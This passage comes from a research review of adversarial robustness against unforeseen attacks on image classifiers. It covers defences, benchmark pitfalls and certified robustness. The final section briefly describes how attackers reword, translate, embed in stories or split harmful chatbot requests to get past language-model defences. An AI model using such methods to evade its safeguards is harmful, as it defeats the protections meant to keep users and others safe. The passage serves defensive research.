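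They also show that perceptual attacks differ from one another. Replacing ℓ2 with ℓ1 inside the perceptual distance changed the ratios, and so did using another optimiser with the same distance. A model trained with one perceptual attack may therefore be weak against another.

Ibrahim and colleagues found some independent evidence that attacks leave recognisable patterns. They trained a classifier to identify which of nine attacks had produced a perturbation, using only the perturbation itself. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing, even though several of the attacks used the same norm and radius.

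The 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the radius was large. With a budget of 1,200, an attack can change 1,200 values by the full range, or every value by about 2/255. The smallest successful ℓ1 perturbations that Liang and colleagues found for a PAT model had a median size of about 391, a third of that budget. They used fewer than 100 images, but the result suggests that PAT gives some protection at smaller ℓ1 radii. When two models both score zero, the test can't show whether one is more robust than the other, but a curve of accuracy against ℓ1 radius could.

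The pattern argument also can't explain all of PAT's results. In Azizmalayeri and Rohban's tests, PAT kept 45.3% accuracy against one kind of warping on CIFAR-10, while the two ℓ2-trained models kept 19.7% and 24.9%. On ImageNet-100, PAT kept 34.5% and the ℓ2-trained model 16.6%. If training on perceptual attacks had the same effect as training on ℓ2 attacks, these gaps should not exist. The ratio measures only how widely a perturbation spreads. Two perturbations with equal ratios can still differ in where they change the image and whether neighbouring pixels move together, which matters a great deal for warping.

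Liang and colleagues are right that an attack's name is poor evidence of novelty. For example, Dai and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 models trained against an ℓ∞ attack, first with that attack alone and then with an unseen recolouring attack as well. Adding the recolouring attack didn't change accuracy, because it fooled the models only on images where the first attack had already succeeded.

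### Variation regularisation and its bound

Most of these defences rest on experiments alone. Dai and colleagues instead start from a theorem about how much worse an unseen attack can be. They split a classifier into a part h, which turns an image into a list of features, and a part g, which turns the features into class scores. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

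V(h, N) = average over x of [ maximum over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Let S be the perturbation set used in training and T a larger set that contains it. L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets. The theorem states that

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how fast the scores can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. The worst image in T and the worst image in S both belong to T, so on average their features differ by at most V(h, T). The scores then differ by at most σ times that distance, and the loss by at most ρ times the difference in scores. If σ = 2, ρ = 1 and the variation is 0.3, the unseen attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.6.

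Nobody can compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an "expansion function" s for which V(h, T) is at most s(V(h, S)) for every model under consideration. The function must also shrink to zero as the variation over S does. Under this assumption, reducing variation over the training set tightens the bound for the unseen set.

The assumption can fail. If S contains only the unaltered image, every model has zero variation over S, however much it varies over T. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists when h is linear (with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions), S is a ball in one norm and T adds a ball in another. For neural networks they have only measurements. They computed variation for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models from each of two kinds of training, and in every comparison a straight line with a fairly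 small slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging, but the theorem requires the relation to hold for every model that training could produce, and for the attack the model eventually faces. They acknowledge that the relation may not hold for neural networks and that the bound can be quite loose.

The defence that follows from the theorem, variation regularisation (VR), adds a multiple of the variation over S to the training loss. It estimates the variation by using PGD to alter two copies of each image at once and push their features apart. The table shows results for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. In the columns for unseen attacks, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both the named attack and the training attack.

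| Training | Unaltered images | Training attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, radius 1 | Warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with VR | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with VR | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The held-out attacks include a larger radius, another norm and a different kind of change, so this test is broader than many. Regularisation helped in almost every column, most of all against warping. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points for the ℓ∞ model and 3 for the ℓ2 model. But in the final column, even the regularised models scored barely above the 10% that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

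Combining the method with PAT worked better. For a ResNet-50 trained at a perceptual radius of 0.5, regularisation raised accuracy against warps from 5.8% to 44.9%, and accuracy against four attack types together from 2.1% to 24.9%. PAT alone reached 27.8% on the same four when trained at a radius of 1, but lost 15 points on unaltered images. The regularised model lost only 1.5 points on unaltered images, but also about 7 points against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. At a training radius of 1, regularisation added just one point to accuracy against the four attack types together. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 score of 29.5 for the combination and 26.2 for PAT alone.

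### Risk extrapolation

Ibrahim and colleagues borrowed a method from research on models that must work in unfamiliar conditions. Risk extrapolation (REx) trains on several attacks and penalises differences between their losses:

training loss = average loss over the attacks + β · variance of the losses

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 on three attacks, and another has 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Both average 1.0, but with β = 10 the training loss is about 5.3 for the first and about 1.1 for the second. The penalty therefore favours models that are similarly robust to all the known attacks, in the hope that they will be similarly robust to new ones.

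The main version trained on unaltered images, ℓ∞ PGD, an ℓ∞ version of DeepFool (which moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary) and the Carlini–Wagner attack in ℓ2. The attacks that no model trained on included PGD and DeepFool at larger radii and AutoAttack at the standard radii. Ibrahim and colleagues report union accuracy.

On MNIST, REx achieved a union accuracy of 25.9% over all the attacks, compared with 3.4% for the best earlier method. On only the attacks that no model had trained on, union accuracy was 34.6% for REx and 9.3% for ℓ∞ training. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 90.0% with REx, down from 99.0% with simple averaging.

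On CIFAR-10, the main gain was from 16.9% to 23.5%, which the table breaks down. "Average" is the same training without the variance penalty, and MSD is the multi-norm method described earlier.

| Test | ℓ∞ training | Average | Average with REx | MSD with REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 80.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.4% | 14.5% | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Attacks unseen by every model | 28.9% | 16.9% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
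| All attacks | 16.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Recolouring | 50.5% | 24.5% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Warping | 12.1% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 22.7% |

The 16.9% belongs to the ℓ∞-trained model, whose worst result was against Carlini–Wagner. Of the two models, only the REx model had trained on that attack. On attacks that were new to both, the REx model was one point behind. The headline comparison is therefore mostly evidence that training on an attack helps against it. The last two rows are better evidence of generalisation, because no model in the table trained on recolouring or warping, and REx improved on ℓ∞ training by 13 and 20 points.

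The union figures also leave out one attack on each dataset because nearly every model failed against it. On MNIST this was PGD at a radius of 0.4. The REx model scored 4.0% against it, so including it would have cut REx's union accuracy from 25.9% to at most 4.0%. On CIFAR-10 it was a stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. The best model scored 5.3% against it, so including it would have cut REx's union accuracy from 23.5% to at most 5.3%. Leaving out the MNIST attack is defensible, since a perturbation of 0.4 can change which digit people see. The CIFAR-10 omission is harder to defend because, although the attack has no fixed radius, Ibrahim and colleagues say its changes tend to be much less visible than those of the usual bounded attacks.

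### Mixed images and learned noise

Some methods broaden the training data without assuming which attacks the model will face. PixMix mixes training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with ℓ∞ training and raised UA2 on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark from 37.3 to 45.1. An ℓ∞-trained model with 50 million generated images scored 51.5 on the same benchmark, so extra training data may help at least as much as PixMix.

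The Meta Noise Generator trains a second network to add useful noise to the training images while the classifier also trains on several attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 21.4 to 51.1, which would be by far the largest gain in this section. But 21.4 is also the score of the ℓ2-trained model that looked doubtful in the previous section. The gain is 11.3 points over the ℓ∞-trained model in that comparison, which scored 39.8.

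Later results for the Meta Noise Generator vary widely between networks. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, retrained it on a mixture of norm-bounded and colour attacks. Under ℓ∞ APGD on CIFAR-10, it kept 40.1% accuracy with a MobileViT network and 1.7% with a ResNet-34, so a score from one network is a poor guide to how the method will do on another.

### A defence from 2026

TaFD uses the differences between attacks as part of the defence. Norm-bounded attacks mostly add fine-grained noise, while colour attacks shift large areas of the image together, so their changes appear at different spatial frequencies. During training, TaFD sorts the known attacks into six groups by their frequency patterns. A small classifier then predicts which group an incoming image belongs to and sends it through a part of the network specialised for that group.

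On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, TaFD averaged 60.2% accuracy over seven attacks, compared with 54.7% for the next best method. It scored 34.4% against the ℓ∞ attack, so its union accuracy can't be higher than 34.4%.

TaFD was tested in only one of the four senses of "unseen" in the first section, a stronger search within the limits used in training. Xie and colleagues trained it on all seven attack types, then tested it with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks increased from 10 steps to 100 and the five colour attacks unchanged. They present a further experiment as generalisation to broader threats. It adds warping and an attack that follows the natural variation of images, but the model also trains on these, so the experiment shows that the method can handle more known attacks.

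They also tried an adaptive attack meant to fool the small classifier and the main network together. It often sent images to the wrong part of the network, but it didn't lower TaFD's accuracy. They suggest that the two goals conflict, which makes the combined attack weaker than an ordinary one. If so, the result is little evidence that TaFD would withstand a better-designed attack on the routing.

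The same experiments do test PUAT, a rival defence from 2024, on a new kind of change. PUAT trains on images from a generative model to resist adversarial examples of any form or size. Xie and colleagues kept its original training, which didn't include their colour attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, PUAT kept 54.3% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack but only 1.2% under ACE, which applies a colour filter to the whole picture. TaFD's 69.6% under ACE isn't a fair comparison, because TaFD had trained on that attack.

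## Why do passed tests fall short of general robustness?

Good results on unseen attacks don't establish general robustness, even if every attack in the test finds all the adversarial examples it could.

1. The model has high average accuracy under several attacks that its designers didn't use in training.
2. It therefore resists each of those attacks.
3. Those attacks represent the others that someone could invent.
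4. An attacker who tries something new will therefore probably fail.

Every step in the argument after the first can fail. It also depends on the attacks having been new to the designers, which becomes less likely the longer a benchmark has been public.

### What an average can hide

Suppose three attacks each fool a model on 40% of images. The average accuracy is 60%, but union accuracy, the share of images that survive all three attacks, can range from 60%, if the attacks all succeed on the same images, to 0%, if the model misclassifies every image under at least one attack.

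| Overlap | Attack A fools | Attack B fools | Attack C fools | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Partial | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20% |
| Minimal | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 1, 2 | 0% |

If a model has 60% accuracy under each of three attacks and the attacks succeed independently, its union accuracy (the share of inputs it classifies correctly under all three) is 0.6³, or about 22%. In general, union accuracy is at most the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 100%).

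UA2, the main score in the rebuilt ImageNet-UA, is an average over eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues' results for each attack set an upper limit on each model's union accuracy.

| Model and training | UA2 | Ceiling on union accuracy | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks | 27.7 | 14.2% | Snow |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ attacks | 25.8 | 8.1% | Kaleidoscope |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ attacks | 22.3 | 2.5% | Kaleidoscope |
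| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks | 19.2 | 0.0% | JPEG |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 attacks | 13.9 | 0.3% | Kaleidoscope |

ConvNeXt-V2-large is 5 points ahead of the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 on average, partly because it keeps 39.1% accuracy against warping. But it has no robustness against the JPEG attack, so an attacker who can use that attack has no reason to try warping.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argues that worst-case analysis distinguishes security from ordinary fault tolerance. DeepSec was a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and it reported averages across several norms. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 5%) and then a random attack in that norm, which no real attacker would do.

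The average also led DeepSec to wrongly favour a simple form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Other researchers' attacks had left that defence with lower accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' method in every norm. Weak attacks can easily cause such errors. If a model keeps 10% accuracy under one strong attack, adding nine weak attacks that each leave it at 90% raises the average to 82%, although the model's union accuracy is still at most 10%.

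A success rate can also mislead simply because it depends on which images the tester counts. DeepSec reported that a one-step attack succeeded 39% of the time against an adversarially trained model and a stronger, iterative version only 16.3% of the time. Carlini found that DeepSec had counted only images that already fooled an undefended model: 134 for the one-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterative one. The one-step attack had therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and the iterative attack on 163.

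### Eight attacks as a sample

Now suppose a model passes all eight attacks in a test, so the average hides no failures. Passing could mean that the model keeps at least half of its usual accuracy. How much could we infer from this about attacks outside the test?

The most favourable assumption is that the tester drew the eight at random from all possible attack types. If a share q of those types would defeat the model, the chance that eight random draws all miss them is (1 − q)⁸. This chance falls to 5% when

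q = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

If a model withstands all eight attacks it is tested on, up to 31% of all attack types could still succeed against it, at 95% confidence. Testing more attacks lowers this figure slowly.

| Random attack types, all passed | Share that could still succeed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing each attack type at many radii doesn't give the same benefit as testing more types. MultiRobustBench's 180 attacks are nine types at 20 strengths each, and a model that resists weak fog will probably resist slightly stronger fog too. Even if the nine types were independent random draws, passing all of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 28% of attack types break the model.

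Benchmark designers choose attacks deliberately rather than at random. Kaufmann and colleagues chose their eight attacks for diversity and effectiveness. PGD can follow a gradient in all of them, and none needs a separate image-generating model or a slow brute-force search. Kang and colleagues also wanted attacks that work on any picture, which ruled out stickers on stop signs and specially made glasses frames. These choices are sensible for a benchmark that many people will run, but they leave out whole families of attack.

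Choosing effective attacks makes the test harder than a random sample would, but leaving out attacks that PGD can't optimise may make it easier. Because fog, snow and Gabor noise are similar attacks, a suite that includes all three also has fewer independent tests than attacks.

There isn't even an agreed population of attacks to sample from. Dai and colleagues point out that infinitely many attacks leave an image's class visibly unchanged. Fog could count as one attack type, or each algorithm for drawing fog could count separately. The share of attack types that defeat a model depends on this choice, so the 31% is best read as a lesson about small samples, not as an estimate for any real model.

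### The attacker's choice

Even if only a small share of attack types succeed, an attacker can try several and keep the one that works. If each new type has a 10% chance of defeating the model, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as accuracy averaged over a distribution of adversaries. Each adversary searches for the worst image it can make, but the type of attack is drawn at random. Dai and colleagues' framework allows either an average or a maximum over attacks. The average is appropriate when the tester knows how often attackers will use each type, and the maximum when attackers can choose freely. The difference is large in practice, since every model on MultiRobustBench did worse than random guessing under its worst attack.

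*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why it is hard to represent an attacker who responds to the model with a sample of attacks. An attack procedure that ignores the model draws its inputs from a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the attack depends on the model's parameters, however, the distribution changes with each new model, and examples collected earlier may not resemble the next attack.

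Mądry's group trained an MNIST model to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In 2018 nobody had broken it within that limit, despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit alone and allowed any change to the background, meaning all pixels more than two steps away from a bright one. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy was 0%.

A second, even simpler attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle, using no information about the model's weights, design or training data. It took a median of six tries to cause an error.

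Training at larger radii can't solve this problem. The background changes are so large in every norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits. Neither attack would have appeared in a test that used only norm-bounded attacks, however many radii it covered.

An attacker may not need to alter an image. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model less secure against this attack. The model mislabels 12.7% of unaltered test images, so the attacker would need about 8 tries on average, compared with 21 against the same kind of network after ordinary training.

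Real attackers often prefer crude methods. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally may crop the video or film a television screen to evade copyright filters, because their viewers will tolerate obvious changes. Spammers make images from scratch, so there is no original picture to measure a radius from. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers had to make unnoticeable changes and found no compelling example.

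### How a benchmark's attacks stop being unseen

Once a benchmark is public, researchers gradually start designing defenses with it in mind. Kang and colleagues anticipated this and advised researchers not to train on ImageNet-UA's six held-out attacks, because that would invalidate the score. They encouraged training on other attacks.

This rule prevents the most direct leak, but designers can also learn from the scores without training on a test attack. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a defence, each with a true score of 40. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 43.7 on average. If the team published only that version, it would report a gain of almost 4 points where there was none.

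Tuning rules can also let through information about the test attacks. The rebuilt ImageNet-UA lets defenders tune on fog but not on the eight core attacks, which include snow and Gabor noise. If these three attacks are still as similar as Kang and colleagues found in the first version, a defender who tunes on fog may gain on two of the core attacks without breaking any rule.

An attack can also move from testing to training because it exposed a weakness. In some of Dai and colleagues' experiments on MultiRobustBench, longer training improved worst-case scores for every type of attack except elastic warping. They then tried training on elastic attacks too. This is a reasonable way to study the weakness, but elastic warping no longer counts as an unseen attack when the resulting models are tested on MultiRobustBench or ImageNet-UA.

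According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the norm-bounded (ℓp) version of the adversarial examples problem meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions essentially optimised the metric directly, and they didn't seem to generalise to other threat models. Gilmer and colleagues relate adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. A benchmark of unseen attacks could lose its usefulness in the same way.

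### The case for held-out tests

Much of this criticism applies to how people use the benchmarks, not to what their designers claim. Kang and colleagues say that ImageNet-UA offers no "exhaustive guarantee over all conceivable attacks". They present it as a varied test of generalisation, similar to training a model on one kind of photograph and testing it on another.

Held-out attacks are also very useful for refuting claims that a defence resists attacks in general. One valid attack that defeats the defence is enough, however the tester chose it. A common set of attacks also makes comparisons fairer than letting each team pick its own. A model that does better on all eight core attacks has a real advantage on those eight, though it may not do better on a ninth.

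Gilmer and colleagues recommend holding out whole families of changes that preserve an image's content, which they call a "more reliable, if still limited" alternative to measuring performance under restricted worst-case attacks. They mainly had random changes in mind, such as random noise in the background. A tester can estimate the error rate under such changes by ordinary sampling, whereas a failed worst-case search may only mean that the search was poor. They add that this approach is unlikely to stop an intelligent adversary. ImageNet-UA optimises its attacks, which makes it a harder test, but a poor search could again be mistaken for robustness.

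Some real threats resemble a distribution of inputs more than an optimiser searching for the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier study of email spam that identified the common trick of deliberately misspelling words that filters look for, and built a filter to resist it. The filter still made errors in the worst case, but it was useful because many spammers were using that trick at the time. A social media site that bans people after their first forbidden upload also limits how much an attacker can search.

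*PRBench*, the benchmark for random perturbations, makes the related argument that the probability of failure may be more useful to know than whether a harmful perturbation exists, because many applications need only keep the risk of error below an acceptable level. In its results from 229 models and seven datasets, adversarial training in most cases improved robustness to both random and worst-case perturbations. Training aimed only at random perturbations did not do the same for worst-case robustness.

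A defence's value also depends on how often attacks occur. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues in the same paper that designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack based on the conditions they expect. In one published comparison, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was better overall than an undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers.

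This is a sensible way to decide, but it requires a reliable figure for accuracy under attack. The comparison used a 10-step attack, and in the outside evaluation described earlier, attacks reduced logit pairing's ImageNet accuracy to 0.6%. At that accuracy, the break-even share of attackers would be far above 7.1%.

### Union accuracy and secret attacks

Reporting union accuracy keeps weak attacks from inflating the result, as they can with an average, because adding an attack can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged. Union accuracy also measures performance against a realistic opponent who knows every attack in the set and uses whichever works on each image.

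Union accuracy still covers only the attacks in the set, not mixtures of them. It can also be too severe, because a single attack that changes what people see in the picture can drive every model's union accuracy towards zero and hide real differences between models. Publishing the accuracy for each attack alongside union accuracy lets readers spot this.

Keeping the test attacks secret addresses a different problem, leakage. An outside tester could hold a set of attacks that the designers have never seen and run them only after the designers submit a final model. This would be more effective than a rule against training on public attacks, because it wouldn't depend on every team following the rule.

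Keeping the attacks secret gives less protection the more they are used. A team that can submit 50 versions and see a score for each can choose the best one, just as with a public benchmark, so the tester would have to limit submissions and replace the attacks from time to time. Secret attacks are also a small, hand-picked sample. Even if the tester had drawn them at random, passing eight would leave the same 31% unaccounted for.

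Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker has to go first. A secret test suite written before the model existed can run attacks whose details are optimised against the model, but it can't include a new kind of change designed to exploit that model's weaknesses. People who have the finished model and time to study it can design such a change, which is why adaptive attacks have overturned so many results for image defences.

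### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness relies on a proof about a whole set of perturbations rather than on tests with a sample of attacks. The proof therefore covers any attack within that set, including those nobody has invented yet.

Randomised smoothing is a widely used method for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For each image, g returns the label that f gives most often across many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value.

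If f gives the top label with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof asks which classifier f would be the most vulnerable while still giving the top label with probability p. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation δ. For that classifier, the probability of the top label after the perturbation is

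Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers this probability from 90% to about 75%. At length 0.64 it falls to 50%, and the top label may no longer be the most likely one. For every other classifier with the same p, the probability is at least this high at each length, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network's design or training.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius a tester can guarantee from p alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same p would change its answer. The actual model may well be robust beyond R, but the tester can't prove it from p.

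Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same label, then p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. This is the same calculation as for the eight attacks, but it is valid here because the noise is drawn at random from a known distribution. The sample can also be much larger than eight. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, with α = 0.001. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.8σ.

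The certificate for each image has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Computing it is also slow, taking 110 seconds for one ImageNet image on the hardware used.

The size of the guarantee depends heavily on the norm. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by the same amount gives an ℓ2 length about 55 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.9/255, well short of the usual 8/255. To reach 8/255 with the same noise, f would have to give the top label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies.

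ImageNet pictures have 150,528 values, so a given ℓ2 radius guarantees an even smaller ℓ∞ radius. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results, with the ℓ∞ radius that each ℓ2 radius guarantees.

| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% | 44% |

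Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ limit below 1/255 allows no change. The first two rows therefore give useful guarantees in ℓ2, but their ℓ∞ guarantees cover only the unchanged image.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similar guarantees in other norms. Two later results show that ℓ∞ is a hard case. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that if noise works in ℓ∞ for every base classifier, its standard deviation at almost every pixel must grow at least in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε√d is 1.74, which is more than the range of a pixel. The exact requirement also depends on a constant and on how clearly the top label leads the others, but for large enough images the noise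 obscures the image.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) similarly shows that a method that knows only the probability of a correct answer under noise can't certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much beyond the order of 1/√d. Ignoring constants, that is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 for ImageNet. Using more information about the base classifier might get around this limit. Neither result rules out other kinds of proof, such as those behind the 93.32% certified accuracy on MNIST mentioned earlier.

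A certificate also gives no guarantee for changes outside its set. Gilmer and colleagues note that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any ℓp norm for most images, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.64 usually won't cover it. Fog, warping and background changes are outside the set for the same reason. Dai and colleagues' bound is meant to cover unseen attacks, but it requires an assumption about the unseen set that nobody can check in advance.

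Even inside the set, the proof guarantees only that the label stays the same, which is a mistake if the perturbation has changed what people see. With smoothing, the proof applies to an ideal classifier g that accounts for all possible noise. The practical version uses a limited number of samples and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make it abstain often with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius R, which could matter if a system must always give an answer.

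Software errors can undermine a proof as well. *Auto-ART* cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### When nobody can write down the perturbation set

All these methods are harder to apply to language models. In an image test, the tester can define the allowed changes with a norm and a radius. An attacker can reword a harmful request to a chatbot, translate it, put it inside a story or split it across several messages, and no simple distance measure separates the versions that keep its meaning from those that don't. Success is also harder to judge, because the tester has to decide whether a long answer is harmful rather than whether a label is wrong.

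One response is to perturb the network's internal activations during training instead of listing possible inputs, as Casper and colleagues (2024) do in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. If many different inputs cause failures through similar internal states, training on those states may protect against inputs nobody has thought of. In tests on images and text, the method usually improved both robustness to new attacks and performance on ordinary data compared with training on altered inputs, but the researchers tested only a finite set of new attacks that they had chosen.

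Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined than small image perturbations, and harder to solve and evaluate. They find this worrying because a decade of work made slow progress even on the image problem, where researchers agreed on what counted as an attack. Results for language models can also change sharply when an attack improves. *Auto-ART* cites a study in which changing the objective that attacks optimise raised their success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.
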